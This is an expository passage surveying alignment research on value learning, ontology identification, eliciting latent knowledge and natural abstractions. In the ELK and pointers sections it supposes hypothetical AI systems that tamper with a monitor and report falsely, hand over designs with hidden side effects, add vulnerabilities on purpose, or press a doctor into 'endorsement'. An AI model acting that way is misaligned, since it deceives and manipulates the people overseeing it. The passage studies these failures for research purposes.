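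The method also depends on tasks with known goals. In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues found that inferring beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known goals. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that an observer cannot separate goals from mistakes using behaviour alone. A researcher can ask someone to land between two flags and be fairly sure that they will try, but can't assign them the values they live by.

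*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also relies on known rewards, but it doesn't model people's beliefs. It trains a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that the network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The paper proves that with enough data these inferences become as accurate as the behaviour allows, provided that people behave the same way after training as during it. If the examples included people who had missed notches, the network could learn to allow for that without explicitly modelling construals. But someone would have to supply the correct rewards for all the examples.

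### What people overlook

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer what people fail to pay attention to. They simulated drivers who plan using only some of the objects on the road. In one test, the driver tends to overlook ice, which makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. Standard IRL couldn't reproduce this driving, even when the researchers gave it the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and discount factor. The simulated driver drove over two icy patches about equally often, but the IRL version drove over one, largely avoided the other, and sometimes never reached the goal.

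This is encouraging, because the agent can tell from a poor fit that it has misunderstood the driver. Steiner's objection concerns models that fit perfectly and so give the agent no sign of a mistake. But the fit was poor partly because the researchers allowed only a few kinds of bonus. If standard IRL could assign a separate reward to every action on every square, it could match the driver's choices much more closely, and the agent would have less evidence of its mistake.

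Banerjee and colleagues' method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. In the simple driving game, it was less successful at recovering a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting one was so large that the drivers usually attended to parked cars anyway, so their driving revealed little about this tendency. In all these tests, the method was given the drivers' rewards and a list of possible habits.

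A robot can also ask people about things they may have overlooked. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy to show it. In the paper's model, the demonstrations depend only on how much the person cares about a feature multiplied by how much attention they pay to it. If they pay no attention to the laptop, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations how much they care about it.

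The robot looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, tells the person it is unsure how to handle them, and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On average, the learned reward function improved when the robot named the feature, but not when it simply asked for more demonstrations or showed what it had learned before asking. The gain was small, about 2% of the range of possible scores. The researchers had also told the participants about all four goals beforehand and made sure the robot always named the right feature. To use the method elsewhere, designers would need a list of features that might matter. In simulations with some irrelevant features, Merker and colleagues asked a language model which features a typical person would care about.

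*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a household robot that infers where a person thinks objects are and picks out the ones it should tell them about. The paper assumes that the person sees perfectly and identifies objects in the same way as the robot. The robot can therefore model a person who is wrong about where the cup is, but not one who has a different idea of what counts as a cup.

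### The same states for both

The maze experiments show that an observer can confidently infer the opposite of a person's preference even when the two agree on almost everything. Both describe the maze with the same squares and the same two goals, and they disagree only about whether people can walk through notches. Their ontologies therefore have the same states but different transition probabilities. In Steiner's objection the states themselves may differ, so the experiments are a mild test of it.

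The experimenters also made the problem easier by including the right construal among the joint observer's options, so the observer only had to decide whether the person understood notches. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features and that a hard-coded list of construals would clearly not be enough. They wanted to show that the problem exists, and they did so with the mazes.

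The other experiments have the same limitation. In Lunar Lander, the algorithm adjusts at most seven numbers in a physics model that the designers supplied. Banerjee and colleagues' drivers can ignore objects on the agent's list but can't think about anything that isn't on it. In each case, the person's model is the agent's model with something changed or left out. But the doctor believes in foul air, which isn't in the agent's model. Removing bacteria from that model would not add foul air, so none of these methods would give the agent the hypothesis it needs.

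*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* goes further by giving the person a separate set of features. It uses an earlier experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from video. The hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but sometimes it only hovered in front of the ball, and people approved because it looked like a grasp. An agent that knows they believed the hand had grasped the ball can attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

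This is close to learning values in the person's own ontology, but it is purely theoretical so far. The theory also assumes that each human feature has a definite strength in every possible history of the agent's world. For the doctor, someone would have to take every possible history of the ward, described in terms of molecules and bacteria, and specify how foul the air was.

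## Can values be translated from human categories into the agent's?

An agent that has learned that the doctor wants fresh air still has to work out which states in its own model count as fresh. Alignment researchers call this the ontology identification problem. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) defines it as connecting an agent's goals to its model so that the goals keep their effect when the model changes.

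Much of the early work considered a single agent that improves its own model, with no people involved. The agent's designers wrote down its initial goal, so researchers could study how to translate it without also inferring anyone's values.

### An agent that makes diamonds

In Yudkowsky's standard example, an agent's only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems to have an exact definition, since we can count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent can also have unlimited computing power, which removes most of the practical difficulties.

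An agent with the universal prior considers every program that predicts its observations. The designers know that each program's output is a prediction of what the webcam will show, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. Even if the best program simulates every atom in the room, nobody knows what format it uses or where to look in it for diamonds. The designers could reward the agent for seeing diamonds on its webcam, but then it could earn the reward by holding a photograph of diamonds up to the lens.

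The designers could instead allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of atoms, with carbon as a built-in type, which makes it easy to count the diamonds in any hypothesis. But suppose the designers know about atoms but not nuclei, and the agent's experiments start to reveal nuclear physics. A person would conclude that carbon atoms contain six protons, and would keep making diamonds. This agent can't do that, because none of its hypotheses describes a world in which atoms have parts. The simplest explanation it has left is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to its webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the computer, and it is hard to say what it would do in ours.

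This agent may accurately predict what its webcam will show. Its goal is correct by its designers' definition, but it no longer values any diamond they have ever seen.

Telling the agent that carbon means "six protons" would fix this case but raise new questions. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. The original definition doesn't settle whether a diamond made of it counts as diamond, because the people who wrote the definition didn't know about neutrons. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that make us care about people. Such cases require a new value judgement. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its definition of a programmer also relies on the old kind of atom, it may not be able to identify them.

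### From four squares to five

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc proposed a way to translate an agent's goals automatically when it adopts a new model. The agent has a utility function U that gives a value to each state in its old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a set of probabilities over the old ones. The value of a new state is then the average of U under those probabilities. If a new state is 70% likely to correspond to an old state worth 10 and 30% likely to correspond to one worth 0, it is worth 7.

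The map should make the two models match as closely as possible. To measure this, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction. The agent can translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and both models should predict the same observations. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises

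Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here Tˣ is a model's table of transition probabilities for action x, and A is its table of observation probabilities. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns of two tables, so it is zero when the tables are identical.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found this as its best map:

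| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth square therefore gets a value of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. Some information gets lost in the middle of the corridor, but that doesn't matter for this goal. If we translate the third square into the old model and back, it ends up as the third square only 28% of the time.

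De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The vacuum cleaner in the earlier example had 10,240 states, so a map to another model of the same size would have about 105 million entries.

De Blanc also requires that the names of the states make no difference, so that only the structure of the two models counts. This is reasonable for a corridor, but it can leave a goal undetermined. For example, a sealed box might contain a lamp that is either red or green, with a button outside that switches the color. The agent wants the lamp to be red but can never see it. The two states behave the same way, so swapping red and green in any map leaves its score unchanged. After a change of model, the agent might try to keep the lamp green instead. Any method that matches models by their predictions will have this problem with states that people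 value differently but that lead to the same predictions, such as the two accounts of the nurse's values.

A finer model can also make distinctions that the old goal didn't cover. Suppose an agent's goal is to be as far right as possible on a line with ten positions, and it then finds that the line has a hundred. If the map sends each block of ten new positions to one old position, the agent will value positions 91 and 100 equally. A map with more gradual probabilities would make it prefer 100. The designers probably wanted that preference, but the old utility function doesn't specify it.

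### Scoring the agent's states by their translation

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, considered using the same kind of map between a person and an agent. Let ω be a complete history of the world as the agent describes it, and let φ(ω) be its translation into the person's ontology, which may again be a set of probabilities. The agent gives each history the score it expects the person to give the translation:

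U_agent(ω) = E[U_person(φ(ω))]

The agent would not need a translation if it planned entirely in the person's ontology, choosing whichever plan the person's own model predicts will turn out best. This would still be useful, because an agent can search through far more plans than a person can. But the agent would also repeat the person's mistakes. In the doctor's case, it would have the room well aired, and the mother would still die. With a translation, the agent can use its own predictions instead.

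In that case, a lot depends on φ. Suppose the doctor values fresh air at 100 and foul air at 0, and the agent is comparing two plans. One is to wash everyone's hands in chlorinated lime, which stinks. The other is to hang up lavender and leave the hands unwashed. In the doctor's model, fresh air smells clean and doesn't cause disease, but in the agent's model these come apart. One translation might go by the smell and another by the disease:

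| | "Fresh" translated by smell | "Fresh" translated by disease |
|---|---|---|
| Wash hands in chlorinated lime | 20 | 95 |
| Hang up lavender | 90 | 10 |

The doctor's values are the same in both columns, and so are the agent's predictions about bacteria. Under De Blanc's criterion, comparing observations favours the smell and comparing the effects of actions favours the disease, so the choice of translation depends on how much weight each comparison gets.

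Here we can tell which translation is better, because we know the doctor wants fresh air in order to keep the mother alive. An agent that knew this could translate "alive" and ignore the air. But it would need to know which of the doctor's values are ends and which are only means, and that isn't obvious from behaviour.

Taylor was pessimistic about the whole approach because the translation would have to be extremely powerful and reliable. People care about their own autonomy, for example, so every history in which the agent manipulates someone should translate into one with little autonomy, which is a complicated concept to get right. Even rare mistakes matter because the agent is looking for the history with the highest score. If the translation badly overrates one history in a million and the agent compares ten million, the agent will probably pick one of the overrated ones.

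### Wanting ghosts to be happy

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* is about what would make a translation correct. People value things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their models of the world. The pointers problem is to say which variables, if any, in the world or in another model of it correspond to these latent variables, and to define "correspond" precisely enough to use it as an objective for an AI. Wentworth argues that without an answer, it isn't clear what learning a person's values would mean, because an agent can't learn a function without having its inputs.

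Some human concepts seem to refer to something that other minds could find. Trees grow in many places, and examining one tells you a lot about other trees. Wentworth expects that an alien with a completely different model of the world would notice this pattern, because it helps with prediction.

Other concepts refer to nothing. Suppose someone wants ghosts to actually be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is not clear what an AI should do for this person. If it uses the person's model of the world, it will predict badly, but if it uses its own, the thing the person cares about is undefined.

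De Blanc's map doesn't help, because it can't leave any new state unmatched. The probabilities it assigns to each new state must add up to 1. If the person's model contains only worlds with happy ghosts and worlds with unhappy ones, the map has to treat every ghostless world as one, the other, or a mix of the two.

Several readers thought the ghosts were less of a problem than Wentworth suggested. Someone can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, without believing in them. Such a person's model already includes worlds without ghosts, so the agent can translate our world into one of those and turn to other things. Pärnpuu gives a similar case, in which someone who has no sister tells an agent to find their sister.

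Abram Demski, an alignment researcher whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name for the problem, replied with a harder version. He described a belief system in which the ancestors are still around to be happy or sad, and almost everything worth doing is worth doing because it makes them happy. An agent that stopped believing in the ancestors and simply dropped the goal of pleasing them would have almost nothing left to do. Pärnpuu describes a similar human case, in which a devout Christian helps the poor because the Bible says to, and then stops believing. She may go on helping the poor and come to justify it by the common good, or she may decide that some of her old goals no longer make sense. The structure of her old and new beliefs doesn't determine which goals she will keep.

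Demski added that ghosts are only an extreme example, because hardly anything people value appears in fundamental physics. This led Demski to the same worry Steiner had raised with Shah.

### Who decides what a concept becomes?

Demski thinks designers shouldn't impose a method of translation, because people have preferences about how their concepts should change. The agent should instead start from human concepts, improve them in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and use the improved versions. It would try to learn how people think they should revise their concepts, which may differ from how they usually do.

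Demski would treat people's beliefs the same way as their values. An AI that has learned someone's values perfectly but is convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese may make plans that the person has no reason to trust. Demski therefore wants the agent to reason from the person's prior as well as their values. If the agent's evidence would persuade the person, it would also persuade an agent using their prior, so the agent loses nothing by using it. Many people dislike this idea because human beliefs are often terrible. Demski agrees, but means the prior that people would endorse after careful thought, which nobody can simply infer directly from their behaviour or their brains.

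Wentworth accepted much of this but was more hopeful about a general method for matching the concepts in two models. The method would have to report when it found no match for a concept, such as that of a ghost, which is much better than returning a wrong match. Wentworth expected such failures to be fairly rare in practice, partly because of a conjecture that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. There is no obviously correct way to handle the remaining failures, and Wentworth agreed that people would need to do some philosophy to deal with them.

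The two proposals could work together. If the method reported that "foul air" had no match, someone could show the doctor a microscope and ask what to do now. But the method might not report a failure, because "foul air" does match bad smells in the agent's model, and bad smells form a pattern that helps with prediction, just as trees do. The agent would then hang up the lavender without warning anyone. An error message is much less useful when a concept matches two things that the person never had to tell apart than when it matches nothing.

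One difficulty with Demski's proposal is that "people" and "endorse" are human concepts too. An agent that translated "endorse" as "say yes when asked" could argue with a doctor all night until the doctor gave in, and count that as endorsement. The proposal is still an improvement, because designers would need to get only a few concepts right at the start and could hope to correct the rest later with people's help.

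### Features and beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, works out the mathematics of learning from a person who has their own categories. The person judges a complete history of events, ξ, by a finite list of features, such as whether a piece of code works. The ontology map λ gives the strength of each feature ω in each history, and R(ω) is how much the person likes that feature. The value of a history is the sum

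G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω).

An ordinary reward function is a special case in which each feature is a single step, made up of a state, an action and the next state, and the feature's strength is the discounted number of times that step occurs. With other features, λ serves as Taylor's translation, converting a history described in the environment's terms into the terms the person cares about.

The person usually can't work out λ. They may see only part of what happened, or may see all of it and not understand it. Someone can read every line of a mathematical proof without being able to tell whether it is correct. So Lang and Forré add a feature-belief map ε, which gives the strengths that the person believes are present after seeing an observation o. The person's feedback is then

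F(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω).

The agent knows λ and ε, receives F, and has to infer R. One of the paper's examples involves code with a security vulnerability that the person doesn't notice. To put numbers on it, suppose the person values working code at 10 and a vulnerability at −50:

| | True features (works, vulnerable) | Believed features | True value | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe code | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
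| Code with a hidden vulnerability | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | −40 | 10 |

The agent can infer that working code is worth 10, but it can't infer how the person values a vulnerability, because the person never believes there is one. Both −50 and +50 fit the feedback. If the agent settled on +50, it would value working code with a vulnerability at 60 and start adding vulnerabilities on purpose.

As in the earlier cases, the agent can't rule out any change to R that leaves all the feedback the same. Lang and Forré call the resulting uncertainty about the values of histories "the ambiguity". In the example, the second entry of R can be any number, so the feedback fixes the value of safe code but leaves the value of vulnerable code open.

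The ambiguity disappears when the agent can write the features of every possible history as a weighted sum of the features the person believes in after some observation. Here it can't, because no multiple of (1, 0) equals (1, 1).

One more observation is enough to fix this. Suppose the person also sees a program with an obvious vulnerability. They believe (1, 1) and give it −40, so the agent can work out that a vulnerability is worth 10 less than −40, or −50. It can then return to the code with the hidden vulnerability and correctly value it at −40, even though the person gave it 10 and still doesn't know about the vulnerability. People therefore don't have to catch every mistake, but they do need to have recognised the same kind of mistake somewhere.

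The person's beliefs don't have to be correct, as long as the agent knows what they are. If the person faintly suspects a vulnerability, with a strength of 0.2, their feedback is 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 0. An agent that knows the strength of the suspicion will again infer −50 for a vulnerability. An agent that thinks the person was sure will infer −10, and will consider vulnerable code worthless when it is actually harmful.

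### What the designers would have to know

To use this method exactly, designers would need to know everything about how the person arrives at their feedback except their values. That includes the list of features and both maps, λ and ε, in full. Lang and Forré admit that "we do not even have an explicit specification of the human's feature set".

They therefore ask when a different model could replace the true one. A substitute covers the true model if, for any values the person could place on their own features, some values for the substitute's features give every history the same worth and every observation the same feedback. If a substitute covers the true model and leaves no ambiguity, the agent can use it and still infer the right value for every history.

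Lang and Forré prove that a model covers the true one if there is a linear ontology translation between them. This requires each of the person's features to be a fixed weighted sum of the substitute features, and the same weights must turn the believed strengths in one model into those in the other. For example, suppose the designers list "works", "leaks passwords" and "crashes", while the person thinks only of "works" and "vulnerable". If the person counts a leak as a full vulnerability and a crash as half of one, their −50 for a vulnerability becomes −50 for a leak and −25 for a crash. The designers don't need to know these weights, because the agent can learn the −50 and the −25 from feedback.

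The designers must still list the right features. If they forgot crashes, no set of weights would work. The same is true if the person minds a leak only when the program is online, because no weighted sum of "leaks" and "online" is zero for each alone and one for both together. The designers would have to add the combination as a separate feature.

Adding many features in an attempt to cover everything makes the ambiguity harder to remove. The agent needs feedback on at least as many independent combinations of believed features as there are independent features, so a million features require at least a million combinations. Some assumptions can bring this number down. In one of the paper's examples, the person's features ignore certain symmetries, as someone laying a table might not care which of two identical forks goes where. The designers can then consider only reward functions that ignore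 the same symmetries, without having to know what the features are.

For realistic cases, Lang and Forré suggest using foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Interpretability researchers have found linear maps from the internal activations of language models to features that people can understand, and coverage requires this kind of translation. Roughly, the activations of a network that sees the whole history would replace λ, and those of a network adapted to believe what the person believes would replace ε. The agent would use the person's feedback to fit values to the activations that replace ε, then apply those values to the activations that replace λ.

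The proposal is preliminary, and it still requires designers to trust that the network's activations contain everything the person cares about, which they can't check directly without a list of those things. But this assumption is weaker than the one in most assistance games, that the person and the agent share a single set of states, and it might be true.

### Asking the agent what it knows

An agent can have a variable that exactly matches a human concept and still not use it as people would like. In the discussion of *The Pointers Problem*, a commenter argued that an advanced AI would understand very well what people mean by their words. Wentworth agreed that it might, but pointed out that the designers also have to find that understanding and connect the AI's objective to it. Suppose an AI learns to maximise how often someone presses a button, and the person offers to press it in exchange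 for a fusion power generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person wants, but a design with nasty side effects would serve its objective just as well, provided the person presses the button before noticing them.

If the AI answered questions honestly, the person could ask about side effects first. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has worked on how to train an AI to answer honestly when it describes the world differently from the people asking. He first considered whether honest answers would be enough. Translating the agent's model into human terms loses a lot of information. The doctor's model has no bacteria, so the translation leaves them out. It would also leave out tiny machines that could quietly take control of the ward.

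Christiano came to think that this was probably not a serious problem, because things people can't understand matter to them only through effects they can understand. The doctor can't ask about bacteria but can ask whether the mother will be ill next week, and an honest agent will use what it knows about bacteria to answer. In a harder case, the tiny machines slightly bias events in people's brains so that the people eventually decide to make paperclips. These events look random to them, but an agent that understands the bias can report that the events all push in one direction. Christiano held this view tentatively, and it depends on people having AI systems about as capable as whatever is causing the trouble.

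If Christiano is right, an agent needs an honest translation of only the concepts people already have, such as "ill", "dead" and "in control", which partly weakens Steiner's objection. The remaining problem is how to get that translation. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

They contrasted two ways in which a trained model might answer questions. A direct translator takes the state of its own model, converts it into human terms and reports the result. A human simulator works out what a person would see and reports what the person would conclude. Let s′ be a state in the agent's model and s a state in the person's. O′(s′) and O(s) are the observations that go with them. The two kinds of model answer from

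- c(s′), where c is the correct map between the models
- P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)), the person's beliefs after seeing what the agent expects them to see.

Suppose the agent has made the monitor always show "normal", the patient is unwell, and the nurse asks how the patient is. The direct translator answers that the patient is unwell. The human simulator predicts that the nurse will see a normal reading and answers that the patient is 99% likely to be well.

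People can only grade answers they can check. If the nurse's conclusions were correct in every graded case, both kinds of model would get full marks, and training wouldn't favour honesty. Christiano worried that it might favour the simulator, because both kinds of model need to represent the person's way of thinking, but the direct translator also needs the map c, which could be very complicated. He wasn't confident in this argument, and he looked for ways around it. For instance, a small change in the agent's world should usually cause a small change in its answers. A simulator would break this rule by suddenly switching from "the patient is well" to "someone has tampered with the monitor" if the fake display had a visible crack. But Christiano couldn't find a way to define a small change inside a model that nobody understands.

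In early 2022, ARC invited the public to propose solutions and received 197 entries in two months. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. ARC limited the problem to "straightforward" questions with unambiguous answers, so solutions did not need to handle ambiguous cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

### Eliciting latent knowledge in 2026

Nobody has solved ELK, and recent theory helps to explain why grading answers is not enough. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the agent's own model. In one example, an agent learns to predict whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. If the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible will predict the engineer's labels.

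If all the labels are correct, an honest agent will also do as well as possible. But training may still produce an agent that simulates the engineer. Friedl and colleagues prove this for cases where some code outside the training data would fool the engineer and the training method doesn't favour any agent over another that does equally well. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour honest agents for some other reason, such as what researchers find when they look inside the agents.

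Much of the current work tries to examine a model's internal states. Earlier experiments showed that simple probes can often recover the correct answer from a language model's activations when the model gives a wrong one. *MechELK* (2026) describes a three-stage method that locates the parts of a network that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, tests whether they affect the network's behavior, and then adjusts the activations so that the knowledge appears in the output. The method found latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases in which the model's own answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model, which has access to the model's internal states and reports what it finds there.

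Other researchers change the training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model learns to produce answers for evaluators of varying quality, and a label gives the quality of each evaluator. In use, the model receives the label for an ideal evaluator, in the hope that it will draw on everything it has learned. This could work well, but it relies on the model generalizing correctly to an evaluator better than any in its training, and feedback during training can't guarantee that.

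*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that assigns separate probabilities to "the patient is well" and "a nurse would say that the patient is well". Another part of the system has to explain each prediction by naming the latent variables behind it, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. If this works, people can word a question to ask either for a translation (whether the patient is well) or for a simulation (whether a nurse would say so). The guarantee covers only knowledge that the model can put into words.

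These methods are mostly aimed at a model that has the relevant human concept but doesn't report the information it contains. The probing experiments, for example, use questions whose answers researchers already know, so they test for unreported facts that people could have stated themselves. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and leave mismatched ontologies to future work. They note that honesty may be hard even to define without this assumption. If the doctor asks whether the air is foul, an agent with no variable for foul air has no most probable value to report.

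## Do capable AI systems come to share human categories?

An agent with no variable for foul air might still predict the doctor well, and Steiner's argument requires only that this is possible. How much designers should worry depends on whether capable systems actually end up with categories very different from people's.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth expects capable AI systems to mostly share human categories. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, because the world's structure makes those concepts useful. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on an AI safety research podcast, Wentworth describes abstraction as mostly a matter of the structure of the world. He also claims that evolution and training select systems whose internal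 organisation reflects that structure.

The interview uses the bacterium E. coli, which swims towards sugar, as an example of a very simple system that tracks something in the world. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar and lose them at a steady rate. If the sugar level stays constant, the number of phosphate groups drifts back to its baseline, so it stays high only while sugar is increasing. The bacterium keeps swimming while sugar is increasing. When sugar is decreasing, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Part of its chemistry therefore tracks whether there is more sugar around it than a moment ago, which is something people also have words for.

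### When a concept is sure to translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when an agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

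- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

If Bob's latent variables also satisfy mediation, then Alice's Λ is a function of them, so anyone who knew the values of Bob's variables could calculate Λ.

Suppose a tank of water is at either 20°C or 21°C, with equal probability, and 100 thermometers hang at each end. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so a single thermometer gives the right temperature only about 60% of the time. Averaging the 100 readings at one end reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.2 degrees, so either end alone gives the right answer about 99.4% of the time. The temperature is therefore nearly redundant. It also mediates between the two ends, because the errors at one end are independent of the errors at the other.

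Bob may have no concept of temperature and instead model the position and speed of every molecule in the tank. But his model has to explain why the two ends agree, and they have only the temperature in common, so his variables must contain enough information to calculate the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the readings at either the left end or the right end as his latent variable. Alice can be sure of calculating her variable from either choice only if each end alone reveals it, which is the redundancy condition.

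The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually agree unless the coin is nearly fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same result.

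Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners may converge on natural latents even when nobody needs a translation. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two sets of observations have in common, so storing it would help a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be determined from either set alone, so tracking it would help a system with unreliable inputs. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

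A patient's health could be a natural latent if it affects enough observable signs. In the earlier example, the agent had only the monitor, and an abnormal reading still left a 30% chance that the patient was well. On a real ward, health also affects a patient's breathing, colour, appetite and survival. If each of several separate groups of these signs is almost enough on its own to tell whether the patient is well, an agent that can explain why the signs agree must represent the patient's health somewhere in its model. It could then represent a case where the patient is ill but the monitor reads normal.

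The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob agree on how to separate X₁ from X₂ and on how likely each combination of the two is, though they can disagree about other observations. The theorem proves that a translation exists but does not find it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The redundancy condition also fails for some things people care about, because they leave few traces. In the hidden genocide example, only one picture in 10,000 shows any sign of the genocide, so a typical batch of pictures doesn't reveal it.

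### Do different models converge?

Some of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing AI models with one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from text and others from images. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for each input.

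*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this convergence was a statistical artefact. On common measures, networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers look more alike by chance. Networks with more layers do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer went with the right texts, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They tested 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text.

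Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. A second measure counts how many of the ten items closest to a given item in one model are also among the ten closest in the other. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. More capable models are therefore increasingly similar in which items they place closest together, but not in how close they place them.

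The agreement may extend beyond close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) connected all the items in each model with links of the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap generally grew with the models' capacity, even after the correction for chance. When shared links also had to be about the same length in both models, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers reach different conclusions about convergence because they use different criteria for it. They add that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

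Agreement about which things are most similar is encouraging, but learning values may require more. Two models could both represent a sleeping patient as more like an unconscious one than like a chair, and still draw the line between "well" and "unwell" in different places. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similar internal structures are not enough to show convergence on a shared model of the world, and recommends looking at how models use their representations in tasks. The models in these comparisons also learned from pictures that people took and text that people wrote, so they may agree partly because human categories were already in their data.

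### Comparing models with people

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared models directly with people. Their human data came from an earlier study in which 12,340 people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out, making 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. Studdiford and colleagues chose 128 of these objects, including a lion, a banjo and a car, and asked each of 77 language models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third.

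The researchers used the answers to build a map for each model, with similar objects close together, and then rotated and scaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. A model's score is the share of the variation in the human map that its own map explains.

Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.45 between score and number of parameters. But when the researchers considered all the design choices together, instruction tuning (the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) was the strongest predictor of score, and the total number of parameters had no clear independent effect. This suggests that human-like categories come partly from training a model to be useful to people, not only from better prediction, though a correlational study can't prove this.

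More capable models weren't always closer to people in judging which objects are alike. Some open models matched people better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did, despite much lower benchmark scores. FastText, a far smaller system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, also did notably well. Models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that models will learn what people care about. Still, these similarity judgments test only a small part of what people know about objects.

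### Orbits and Othello

A model can predict very accurately without the categories its designers expected. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers.

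Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues found five different nonsensical formulas in five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

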